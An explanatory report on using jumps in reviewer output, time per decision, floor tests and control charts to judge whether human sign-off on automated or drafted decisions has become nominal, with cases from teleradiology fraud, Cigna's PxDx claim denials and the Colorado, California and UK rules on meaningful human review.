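# Sudden jumps in reviewer output as evidence that human sign-off has become nominal

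## What human sign-off is meant to do, and why output volume is watched

A radiologist is a doctor who interprets X-rays, scans and other medical images and reports the findings to the doctor who requested them. The radiologist often starts from a draft by a trainee or a piece of software, and the report takes effect when the radiologist signs it. A surgeon who has never seen the images may then operate based on a few paragraphs of text.

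The surgeon relies on the radiologist's signature. By signing, the radiologist confirms that they opened the images, understood them and judged whether the draft describes them correctly. The signature also implies that the radiologist could have said no, since signing adds nothing if the signer cannot change the draft. Many other kinds of work also use sign-off. For example, engineers approve software changes before release, and managers confirm the rejection of job applicants. Sign-off means that a person records their approval of a decision, report or change and takes responsibility for it.

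A sign-off record proves that someone signed, but not that they examined the work first. Signing without the examination that the signature should certify is called nominal review, or rubber-stamping. Prosecutors and journalists in the United States have exposed apparent cases among radiologists and among doctors who reviewed claims for the insurer Cigna. Because a nominal signature looks the same as a real one, people who suspect nominal review look for other evidence, and the easiest to find is the number of signatures.

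### Measures of a reviewer's work

Throughput is the number of items a reviewer completes in a given time. Time per decision is how long the reviewer spends on one item, which an organisation can measure directly or estimate by dividing working time by items completed. Suppose a radiologist signs 60 reports in an eight-hour day, or one every eight minutes. If the count rises to 160 a day the next month, the average falls to three minutes. The radiologist's baseline, or usual level, is 60 a day. A supervisor who notices the jump may raise a flag, which marks the radiologist for closer examination but is not a finding of fault. If the radiologist read every image properly, the flag was a false alarm.

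Organisations watch output volume largely because they already have the figures. Software that collects approvals usually also counts and dates them, but the examination happens mostly in the reviewer's head. "We tracked how fast. We never tracked how," Staney (2026) writes of recruiting in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. After 20 years in the field, Staney cannot recall anyone asking a recruiter to show how they reached a decision.

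Another common measure is the override rate, the share of proposed decisions that the reviewer changes or rejects. A rate near zero may mean that the reviewer isn't checking the drafts, or that the drafts are good and need few changes, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how good the drafts were.

A low override rate can also come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion unexamined. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites an experiment on this in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In it, 27 radiologists evaluated 50 mammograms, with an AI system suggesting a category for each. Accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists. The radiologists were evaluating the images themselves, so a wrong suggestion can mislead even a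 reviewer who looks.

The EDPS concludes from such findings that a process is in effect automated when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. One example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision and frequently followed the tool. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias. That may be right, but frequent agreement is weak evidence for it, because officers who thought hard about each suspect would also have agreed often with a tool that was often correct.

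### Three claims that people run together

When someone concludes from a jump in output that sign-off is empty, they may mean that reviewers did not review the work, that they reviewed it less carefully than before, or that their decisions got worse. The jump is much better evidence for some of these claims than for others.

Output volume bears most directly on whether any review took place, because reviewing takes time. If a radiologist signs reports faster than anyone could open the images, some of the images went unopened. A rise that still leaves enough time to look at the images doesn't prove that any were skipped.

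A reviewer can review some cases properly and rubber-stamp others. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found both kinds of review within single hiring processes. Its *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study of a manager whose software scores each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice looks first at the greens, reviews some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that the manager had rubber-stamped the red rejections. The average review time across all candidates would hide this, since the time spent on the greens would make up for the glances at the reds.

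Throughput is a much weaker guide to whether review has become less careful. Less time per item may mean that reviewers are paying less attention, or that they are paying the same attention to easier items or to drafts that need less correction. Care can also lapse without any change in review time, because a reader who has accepted a wrong suggestion may spend just as long on an image as one who has not.

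Throughput alone is least informative about whether decisions got worse. Suppose 99 in 100 draft reports are correct. A radiologist who signs them all unread will be right 99 times, the same as a conscientious colleague who reads them all but misses the one error. Patients' results would be the same in both cases, even though the first radiologist falsely certified that the drafts had been reviewed and the surgeon who relied on a second check did not get one.

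Real involvement can likewise fail to improve a decision. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions. Some participants received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The investigators did not find that participants followed the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Someone has to examine the decisions to learn whether they got worse.

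Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government ran Robodebt, a scheme that matched tax records against the income welfare recipients had declared and sent debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy, and widespread injustice followed. Because management had asked for high output, a supervisor watching only for employees with unusual output could have missed the problem.

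### Why the question presses now

AI tools can increase the number of drafts and recommendations much faster than organisations can add people to check them. The ICO found that employers could not consistently show how they kept hiring managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. Staney describes the same problem for recruiters, where the same small team has more positions to fill and so less time for each list of candidates. He also cites a JobAssist survey of close to 5,000 workers. Among those who used several AI systems, 59% called managing and delegating to them a meaningful part of their job, but only 24% said this work appeared in their job description or performance goals.

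This makes a jump in output harder to interpret. Employers buy these tools to help people get through more work, so output should rise after a successful introduction even if every reviewer remains careful. But output can also rise because the tools give tired reviewers plausible work that they approve without reading.

Lawmakers and regulators increasingly expect organisations to show that a person really reviewed a decision. UK law treats a decision as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement, and the employer must then apply further safeguards. Most employers in the ICO's inquiry thought that their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence indicated that the decisions were in practice solely automated.

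### What the rules require of the reviewer

Colorado's approach is the most detailed. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates automated tools that influence important decisions about people, in fields such as hiring, housing, lending and health care. It excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, draft or organise information for human review of administrative processing, so many AI drafts fall outside it. The state's Attorney General adopted detailed rules on November 19, 2026, which take effect with the law on January 1, 2027. Enforcement will probably come later, because a federal court stayed it in April in a challenge by the AI company xAI to an earlier version of the law, as the National Law Review reports. Staney writes that the stay lasts until two weeks after the judge rules.

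Human review matters at two points in the Colorado scheme. The first is the decision itself, because the law applies only where a tool "materially influences" the outcome. Under the adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, the state presumes such influence if an employer saw the tool's score or recommendation about a person before or while deciding. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so, and had the authority and expertise to reach their own view. Decisions that went against the tool also count as evidence. A hiring manager who studied work samples and interviewed every candidate can probably rebut the presumption, but one who took the top name on the list cannot.

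Time was a late addition to this list. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, proposed two possible standards for "materially influence". Both listed evidence an employer could bring, such as the decision-maker's authority or a judgment recorded before the tool's output arrived, but neither mentioned how long the decision-maker had. Staney concludes that Colorado "now reads that speed as evidence". That goes somewhat further than the words he quotes, which let an employer cite adequate time in its own defence but do not treat a short time as proof that the review was nominal.

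In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected to an October draft that presumed a tool had influenced any decision that matched its output. Crenshaw argued that this would penalise accuracy, because the presumption would cover even a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion on independent grounds. The argument is sound as a point about evidence, for the same reason that a low override rate proves little. But the draft also let the employer rebut the presumption by showing independent review, so a careful reviewer would need to keep records that a careless reviewer would be unable to produce.

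The later point comes after an adverse decision, when the person affected may request "meaningful human review" where commercially reasonable. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the Act requires a trained reviewer who has authority to approve, change or override the decision, considers the primary evidence, has information about the system's inputs and limitations, and does not default to its output. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) proposed also protecting reviewers from steering by upper management and from retaliation. The same draft would have required organisations to keep the times of each review, a list of the evidence available to the reviewer and a written justification for the result.

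One example in the August draft shows how short a proper review could be. A shop's automated system refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer asks for human review. The reviewer checks that the system worked as intended, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal. Under the draft, the reviewer does not need to re-examine the underlying evidence.

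California's rules, which take effect on the same day as Colorado's, contain a simpler test. According to *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A business that uses the output without such involvement has let the tool "substantially replace" human decision-making, so the rules apply to the tool.

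The ICO applies a similar test in the UK. A person must be able to exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. The ICO's *Human review*, written for organisations preparing for an audit, lists the practical conditions for this: training, independence, a manageable caseload, enough staff for reviewers to give "appropriate time" to their tasks, and a log of overrides with the reasons for them.

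The EDPS paper explains why formal authority is not enough, though it offers no legal interpretation. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories of support, and its advisers had the power to override the result. Excessive workloads, insufficient training and unclear guidance made overriding difficult, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. Where overrides were prohibited, an adviser could have spent half an hour on a file and still been unable to change the result.

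None of these standards specifies a review time in seconds or minutes. Colorado's phrase is "time reasonably necessary", and the EDPS recommends "appropriate and sufficient time". The EDPS gives a good reason for not setting a figure: checking that a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. Colorado does set deadlines for the review that follows an adverse decision, with 10 days to confirm the request and 45 to finish, but these limit only how slow a review may be. A supervisor who thinks a radiologist is signing too fast has to work out separately how long the reading should take.

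## What time per decision can prove: the arithmetic

A supervisor who suspects a reviewer signs too fast can make two calculations. The floor test compares the reviewer's working hours with the least time the work could take. The change test compares the reviewer's output with their own baseline. A reviewer can pass either test and fail the other, and only the floor test can come close to proving that items went unexamined.

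### The floor test

Suppose a reviewer works H hours and signs N items, and no competent person could take in an item in less than the floor time of t hours. Fully examining k of the items takes at least k × t hours, and the reviewer worked only H. So k is at most H/t, and the share of items that the reviewer fully examined is at most H/(N × t).

Suppose a reviewer signed 400 draft letters in an eight-hour day, and each letter needed at least two minutes. The reviewer had 480 of the 800 minutes needed, a ratio of 0.6, so at least 160 of the letters did not get a full examination. The real number is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that the reviewer read at top speed all day without a break. The ratio doesn't show which letters the reviewer neglected, or whether they skipped some or skimmed them all. If the ratio is 1 or more, the reviewer had enough time, but the ratio doesn't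 show whether they used it well.

The calculation doesn't need a baseline or a comparison with colleagues, so it still works when a whole department has sped up together, as the Robodebt employees may have done under their output targets. But the hours, the count and the floor time must all be right, and the floor time is the hardest to establish.

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 500-word letter takes just over two minutes. Many competent people read faster, though, so the average is a poor choice for the minimum time a review should take. *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, a paper on speed reading, gives a usual range of about 200 to 400 words a minute for good readers with a college education. At 400 words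 a minute, the letter takes 75 seconds, so a reviewer who signs one every 90 seconds could be reading each in full, even though an average reader could not.

The minimum time also depends on what the review requires. If the letter comes from a template and only 50 words differ from one customer to the next, a reviewer who knows the template can check it in seconds. Checking a radiology draft takes longer than reading it, because the radiologist has to look at the images too.

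*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on keeping human review workable as AI-written submissions multiply, applies a formula of the same form to whole institutions. It divides the available reviewer time by the number of submissions times the time needed to review each one at the depth the institution requires. If the result is below 1, either some submissions go unreviewed or reviewers examine each one less thoroughly. The time needed per submission will usually be longer than the floor, so an institution can fall below 1 while every reviewer still passes the floor test.

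### A floor test on American doctors

Economists have applied the floor test on a large scale to look for false billing. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays doctors according to codes for the services they provide. Many codes have a typical duration, such as 60 minutes for a complex first office visit. In *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked*, Fang and Gong (2017) added up the time implied by each doctor's codes. About 2,300 doctors had billed for more than 100 hours a week on Medicare patients alone, which the economists considered implausible. These doctors made up about 3% of those with at least 20 hours of such work.

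Like the floor test, this approach uses existing records and does not depend on how sick a doctor's patients are. But Matsumoto (2020), in a comment under the same title, found problems with both the times and the counts. The time estimates reflected what a typical doctor needs, so the test could flag doctors for being efficient. Some of the counts were far too high. When one doctor performed cataract surgery and another handled the 90 days of follow-up care, some claims recorded the follow-up as a quantity of 90, and the original method counted it as 90 complete operations.

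Matsumoto re-ran the test on claims from a 5% sample of Medicare patients, scaled up to estimate each doctor's full workload. Correcting the times and the counts reduced the number of flagged doctors from 2,614 to 975. In their reply (2020), Fang and Gong accepted that overcounting was an issue but disputed how well the sample could measure it. In the online appendix to their reply, they reported that fixing the time estimates alone reduced the flags for 2012 from 2,292 to 1,845. They also objected to some of Matsumoto's stricter variants, such as counting only the time spent on the procedure itself, arguing that such lower bounds can be too conservative to be useful.

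A lower floor protects fast workers but lets more false billing through. Matsumoto's caution seems right for an accusation against a named person. An average time is enough to choose whom to look at, but it can't support a claim that the work was impossible.

An impossible total proves that at least one input is wrong, but not which one. After both corrections, Matsumoto's estimates still have 150 doctors working more than the 168 hours in a week. Some may have billed improperly, but scaling up from a small sample could also have inflated their totals, and some may have billed for procedures that colleagues partly performed. Similarly, a log may show a reviewer signing 300 items in a minute because one click released a batch that the reviewer had read over the previous week. Once the supervisor has ruled out such causes, almost the only remaining explanation is that some items were not reviewed.

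### The change test

Most jumps in output leave the time per decision well above the floor, so supervisors usually must rely on the change test. The standard tool for this is the control chart, which factories use to detect when a process has shifted.

Suppose a reviewer signs an average of 40 items a day, with a standard deviation of 8, which measures how far daily counts typically stray from that average. On a Shewhart chart, the simplest control chart, the supervisor draws limits three standard deviations, or 24 items, above and below the average, at 64 and 16. The supervisor then flags any day outside those limits.

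This works well for large jumps and badly for small ones. If the reviewer's average rises to 48, the limit of 64 is two standard deviations above the average. The daily count exceeds it on only about 2.3% of days, so the supervisor waits about 44 days on average for a flag. If the average rises to 60, the limit is only half a standard deviation above it, and the average wait is about three days.

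A cumulative-sum chart, or cusum, detects small rises sooner because it adds up evidence from successive days. The supervisor chooses an allowance, here half a standard deviation or 4 items, and a threshold, here five standard deviations or 40 items. Each day they subtract 44 from the day's count, add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it is negative. They flag the reviewer if the total exceeds 40. Suppose the reviewer signs 50, 41, 55, 52, 47, 58 and 49 items on seven successive days. The running total is then 6, 3, 14, 22, 25, 39 and 44, so the reviewer is flagged on the seventh day, although no single count reached 64. A second running total works the same way for falls.

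The table gives the average wait for a flag on each chart. The figures come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, and *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control chart*, a guide from the statistical software company JMP.

| New daily average | Rise in standard deviations | Days to a flag, three-sigma limit | Days to a flag, cusum |
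|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (no change) | 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 44 | 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 48 | 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 56 | 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 64 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The top row gives the time between false signals when nothing has changed. At one every 370 working days per reviewer, an organisation that charts 200 reviewers would get about 135 a year, roughly half of them for unusually low counts.

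A flag on either chart is good evidence that the reviewer's output has changed, but not of why it changed. In an eight-hour day, a rise from 40 items to 60 cuts the average time per decision from 12 minutes to 8. If the floor time is two minutes, the floor test can rule out a full examination of every item only when the reviewer signs more than 240 in a day. Between 64 and 240 items, the chart raises a flag but the floor test can't rule out that every item was fully examined. Adjusting for case mix can rule out easier items as the cause, but not better drafts or a longer working day.

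The tests can also disagree in the other direction. A reviewer who has signed 300 items every day since they were hired shows no jump in output but fails the floor test.

### Why daily counts swing so widely

The waiting times in the table assume that the supervisor knows the reviewer's true average and standard deviation. A supervisor who takes the standard deviation from the Poisson model, a standard formula for counts of events that happen independently at a steady rate, instead of measuring it may get the wrong figure. In that model the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the average, so an average of 40 items a day would mean a standard deviation of about 6.3 rather than 8.

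Real counts usually vary more than that, which statisticians call overdispersion. A reviewer's work does not arrive independently or at a steady rate. Meetings and half-days off lower some counts, batches of near-identical items raise others, and hard cases tend to come in clusters. *Early detection of new pandemic waves* describes a similar effect in daily infection counts, where cases come in groups because people in one household infect each other.

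If the supervisor uses the Poisson figure, the upper limit falls from 64 to 59. A reviewer whose true standard deviation is 8 would then be falsely flagged for high output about once every 113 days instead of once every 741. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* describes the same fault in charts of proportions, where the limits can be too close together when samples are very large, so too many points are marked as unusual.

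*Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* applied such limits to audit data from 41 institutions. Several were outliers at first, but after a correction for overdispersion, only one hospital still looked worse than expected and only one looked better. A supervisor can avoid much of this problem by calculating the standard deviation from the reviewer's own past counts. Even then, a busy fortnight can set off a cusum chart, because the chart adds up high days regardless of their cause.

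### How many flags are right

If few reviewers sign without reading, most flags can be false alarms even when only a small share of the other reviewers are wrongly flagged. For example, an organisation might have 200 reviewers, 10 of whom sign without reading. If its flag marks 70% of those 10 and 5% of the other 190, it will mark on average 7 reviewers who sign without reading and 9.5 who do real reviews, so only about 42% of its flags will be correct.

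A flag is 14 times as likely for a nominal reviewer as for a careful one (70% divided by 5%). This likelihood ratio measures the flag's strength as evidence. Before the flag, the odds that a reviewer was nominal were 10 to 190, or 1 to 19. Multiplying these odds by 14 gives 14 to 19, which is again a probability of 42%. A supervisor who then obtains independent evidence, such as the reviewer's response to a seeded error, can multiply the new odds by that evidence's likelihood ratio.

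Now suppose the organisation introduces a drafting tool that speeds everyone up, and the share of careful reviewers wrongly flagged rises from 5% to 30%. The flag still catches 7 nominal reviewers, but it also catches 57 careful ones, so only 7 flags in 64, or 11%, are right. The likelihood ratio has fallen from 14 to 2.3. Even if the tool also pushed all 10 nominal reviewers over the limit, they would be only 15% of the people flagged. A jump in output is therefore weakest as evidence just after a new tool arrives, when supervisors are also most likely to see one.

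These rates are invented, and the share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common nominal review is. If 100 of the 200 reviewers were nominal, the original flag would mark 70 of them and 5 careful reviewers, so 93% of flags would be right. A supervisor rarely knows how common nominal review is in their organisation. Someone who already believes rubber-stamping is widespread will treat a flag as almost certainly right, while a colleague who trusts the staff will dismiss the same flag.

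The floor test does better here because a correctly set floor almost never flags a careful reviewer. Suppose it catches only 2 of the 10 nominal reviewers but wrongly flags one careful reviewer in 1,000. About 91% of its flags would then be right. It would miss the other 8 nominal reviewers, who sign without reading but take long enough that they could have read.

### When review stops and output stays the same

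Some of those 8 might never show a jump, because many reviewers can't choose how much work they get. If a system assigns 40 items a day, a reviewer who stops reading them still signs 40, but finishes by mid-morning and spends the rest of the day on something else. Throughput doesn't change, and neither does time per decision if the organisation calculates it by dividing the working day by the number of items.

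Timing each item directly would expose the early finish, but only if the reviewer closes the items promptly. An access log records that a file was open, even if the reviewer was doing something else. A reviewer who knows that the organisation tracks review time can also wait before signing.

A slow decline in reading is also hard to see, because the baseline rises with the reviewer's output. Suppose a supervisor compares each day's output with the reviewer's average over the previous 60 working days, and the reviewer reads a little less each month, so that daily output rises by one item a month. Typical output is then never more than about two items above the average. After 20 months the reviewer signs 60 items a day instead of 40, and the comparison has given no clear warning.

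The supervisor can prevent this by fixing the baseline to a stated period. A cusum with a fixed baseline can detect gradual drift as well as sudden shifts, according to JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*. Naito similarly recommends measuring the complexity of submissions against a fixed set of past ones, ideally from before generative AI became widespread, and revising that set only by a scheduled and published decision. However, a fixed baseline for reviewers goes out of date. After a useful tool arrives, the chart will flag nearly every reviewer until someone resets the baseline, and the new baseline may include any nominal review that began when the tool arrived.

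Naito also explains why a whole institution can stop reviewing without any visible break. If the workload (the number of submissions times the time each one needs) grows by a constant percentage each year while hiring adds a constant number of reviewers, the workload eventually exceeds the time available. More staff only delays this point. If the workload grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers, with no further hiring, delays it by 2.6 years.

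Naito writes that when the limit is exceeded, "institutions do not stop". Reviewers keep approving submissions, and the institution keeps reporting its throughput. Some reviewers decide submissions in batches with little examination, and others rely on signals such as the applicant's reputation. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) makes a similar argument about software agents whose work needs human approval. Once decisions arrive much faster than people can verify them, approval remains a formal requirement but no longer depends on understanding.

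Error counts may look normal as well, because an institution can count only the errors it catches. Suppose 1,000 submissions arrive, 2% contain an error, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They find 16 and miss 4. If submissions double at the same error rate and hurried reviewers catch only 40%, they still find 16 but miss 24. The records show twice the output and the same number of errors caught, which a manager could easily mistake for success.

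Naito's argument is theoretical, and he describes its central constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis. He cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. This supports the link between time and quality, but it doesn't show how often overloaded institutions hide the problem. The argument applies mainly where anyone can submit work, as with patents or academic papers. Naito excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, where the institution controls the caseload.

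### Time thresholds in educational testing

Educational testing has the closest developed method for using time to distinguish real effort from nominal effort. Students sometimes click through a test that doesn't affect their grades. Researchers call this rapid guessing, which *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification* (2026) describes as answering a question "too quickly to have fully considered it".

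In 2005 Wise and Kong proposed a measure called response-time effort. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes it as the share of questions on which a student took longer than a low threshold. Students with lower response-time effort tended to do worse on the test.

Later researchers developed several ways to set the threshold. A common one sets it at 10% of the average time students spend on the question, capped at 10 seconds. A question that takes a minute on average would have a threshold of six seconds. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* chose this rule because it rarely mistakes a real attempt for a guess, and accepted that it would miss some guesses. *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time* compared thresholds of 10%, 15% and 20% to balance the two errors. *Measuring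 student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) compared several methods and settled on five seconds for every question. It also describes a common rule that excludes students who guessed rapidly on more than 10% of the questions.

Researchers can check these thresholds against the accuracy of the answers. On a question with four options, a student who guesses blindly is right about 25% of the time. According to *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?*, answers faster than a good threshold should be right about as often as chance, and slower answers clearly more often. This is strong evidence because an answer's accuracy is a separate fact from its speed, though it is less independent where researchers also used accuracy to choose the threshold. Some methods assume that fast answers are no better than chance, but a student who knows the answer at once may be both fast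 and right. *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification* lists this assumption among the methods' limitations.

Slow answers don't prove effort either. Students taking the quantum computing survey could leave the page while the timer ran, and *Identifying quality responses using an analysis of response times* notes that a slower response may not reflect full engagement with the question.

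Organisations could usefully borrow the practice of judging each item separately. If a reviewer spends 23.5 minutes on each of 20 items and 30 seconds on each of another 20, the average is an unremarkable 12 minutes, but a two-minute minimum for each item would flag half of them. It would also catch the glances at red candidates in the ICO's case study. The 10% rule is less suitable because it depends on how long everyone else takes. If most reviewers in a department stop reading, the average falls, and so does the threshold.

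The check against chance is harder to apply here, because unread approvals are nearly always right when the drafts are good. If 1 draft in 100 contains an error, the organisation would need to re-review about 300 fast approvals to tell real reading from none. If nobody had read them, there would be only about a 5% chance that all 300 were free of errors, so a clean result would be fair evidence that someone had. Seeding the drafts with deliberate errors reduces the sample needed, because it makes errors more common.

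## Cases in which records exposed sign-off without review

Prosecutors, journalists and lawyers have used workplace records to show that people signed work they had not reviewed. The proof usually came from specific evidence, such as logs of who opened which images or testimony from the people who signed. The number of signatures was rarely enough on its own, though it is usually the best-known fact about these cases.

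### Reddy Solutions

Rajashakher Reddy, a doctor, founded a company that read X-rays and scans remotely for hospitals in Georgia and Alabama. He signed more than 70,000 reports between May 2007 and January 2008, but computer records showed that he had viewed the images fewer than 5,900 times, according to Ridley's *Teleradiology firm executive convicted of fraud*. Even if each viewing was for a different report, Reddy signed more than 64,000 reports, about 92% of them, without looking at the images.

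This comparison is much stronger evidence than Reddy's pace alone, because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how long a reading should take. If he worked 220 hours a month, or ten hours a day for 22 days, he had about 90 seconds for each report. Most of the reports were on X-rays, which a radiologist can often read that quickly.

Assistants who were not doctors had examined most of the images and written the reports. Prosecutors said that Reddy sometimes told employees to sign for him and at other times logged in only to sign. Employees used his password, at his direction, to sign dozens of reports in his name while he was on planes without internet access.

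When the government demanded the records of who had viewed which images, Reddy told employees to destroy them and create false ones showing that he had viewed the images, according to employees' testimony at his trial. An access log is therefore strong evidence only if the reviewer can't rewrite it.

A federal jury convicted Reddy of 29 counts of fraud and one of obstruction of justice, and acquitted him of five other counts of wire fraud.

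### The Radiology Group

The Radiology Group, an Atlanta company, also read scans remotely. Contractors in India, who were not licensed to practise medicine in the United States, examined the images and drafted the reports. A US radiologist then had to review the images independently, correct the draft and sign it. In March 2024 the company and its chief executive, Anand Lalaji, agreed to pay $3.1 million to settle a civil fraud case, as prosecutors announced in *U.S. Attorney Announces $3.1 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Radiology Company*.

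In the *Complaint-in-Intervention of the United States*, prosecutors alleged that the company's internal reports showed certain radiologists signing over 10,000 reports in a month. The defendants' admissions do not include this figure.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't prove that anyone skipped the images. A radiologist who worked 220 hours that month would have had 79 seconds for each report. That pace is possible for plain X-rays, which have only a few images each, but not for CT scans, which the complaint says have from 50 to more than 1,000.

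Whether the radiologist had time to read a mixture of X-rays and CT scans depends on the share of CT scans. If an X-ray takes at least one minute and a CT scan at least five, reading 10,000 X-rays could take as little as 167 hours, which fits within the month. Each CT scan that replaces an X-ray adds four minutes to that minimum, so the radiologist runs out of hours once CT scans exceed 8% of the total. A supervisor who knew only the monthly count could not tell whether they did.

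A second total is even weaker evidence. In the *Stipulation and Order of Settlement and Dismissal* (2024), the defendants admitted that one person, identified as Radiologist A, signed more than 100,000 reports between April 2013 and July 2019, the period the case covered. If Radiologist A worked 220 hours a month throughout, there would have been about ten minutes for each of 100,000 reports.

The times for individual reports were much more damaging. The defendants admitted that Radiologist A often approved CT reports in under 30 seconds. In December 2017 he approved a report on a scan of the abdomen and pelvis in under 16 seconds. Someone reading at 400 words a minute would read about 107 words in that time, with none left to look at the images. The defendants accepted that he could not have reviewed all the images and properly considered whether the report needed changes.

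In 2017 the company began tracking how long its radiologists spent on images and reports, and it found Radiologist A's times "notably short", particularly for MRI and CT scans. In October it advised him to achieve "more realistic" times. He approved the 16-second report two months later.

Asking for more realistic times was a poor remedy, because a radiologist could comply by leaving each report open for longer. The company needed to find out whether Radiologist A was looking at the images. It already had another reason to doubt this, because hospitals had complained repeatedly that he left the critical-finding mark off reports when a patient needed it. Only the US radiologist could add that mark, as the contractors in India had no access to the function.

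These complaints were useful because even an accurate draft could not include the critical mark. The complaints alone would not have proved that review was nominal, since a radiologist who read the images might still forget the mark. Together with the 16-second approval, they make an innocent explanation hard to believe.

A whistleblower lawsuit, not the company's timing records, brought the case to light. The company's former director of operations and a radiologist who had worked for it as a contractor filed the suit in April 2019, about two years after the tracking began.

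### Cigna's batch denials

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") for some of these denials. The system compared the treatment on each claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair was not on Cigna's list of accepted combinations, the claim went to a company doctor for denial.

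Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said that doctors approved the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second average, but the number of denials is evidence of brief review even without it. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had spent 440 working hours on nothing else, she would have had 13 seconds for each claim, which might be enough to compare two codes but not to study a patient's medical history.

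Cigna replied on its website that PxDx only matches codes and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as vitamin D tests and chemical peels. According to the company, 94% of the claims that PxDx processes are paid automatically, and its denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna claims. Cigna also said that the check happens after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from receiving care, and that the patient's doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) rejected descriptions of the software as artificial intelligence or an algorithm. In its formal answer to a lawsuit over the system, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

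Cigna's lawyers went further in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in that lawsuit. They wrote that Cigna's doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. They called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another.

These replies are hard to reconcile. A doctor who only checks whether two codes match has almost nothing to judge and can reasonably work fast. A doctor could also decide once that a particular diagnosis does not justify a vitamin D test, then apply that decision to hundreds of claims. But reading the details of each claim takes longer than the reported average of 1.2 seconds, which is enough time to read about eight words at 400 words a minute. Cigna's doctors could have reviewed each claim individually only if that average is badly wrong.

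The speed and batching of the denials don't show how many were mistaken, but ProPublica describes one that was. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay and rejected his first appeal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals would reveal few mistakes.

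### The lawsuit over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They alleged that their insurance plans required a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because its medical directors used PxDx to make the denials.

Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of the plans in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). That reading would let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which he found contrary to the plans' plain language. Because he had to assume at this stage that the patients' allegations were true, his ruling bears on what a promised review must involve but does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

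The judge also dismissed part of the case because records showed that Cigna had denied the claims of three of the six patients without using PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial leads to a separate letter setting out the codes and the coverage policy, and that Cigna had sent no such letters for these patients' claims. The patients offered no evidence to the contrary.

By August 2026 Cigna had turned over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that the two sides filed that month. They proposed that the patients apply by October 29 to represent everyone in the same position, and that Cigna respond by January 11, 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027. It had not yet ruled on whether the doctors' review was real.

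### Cigna's dashboards

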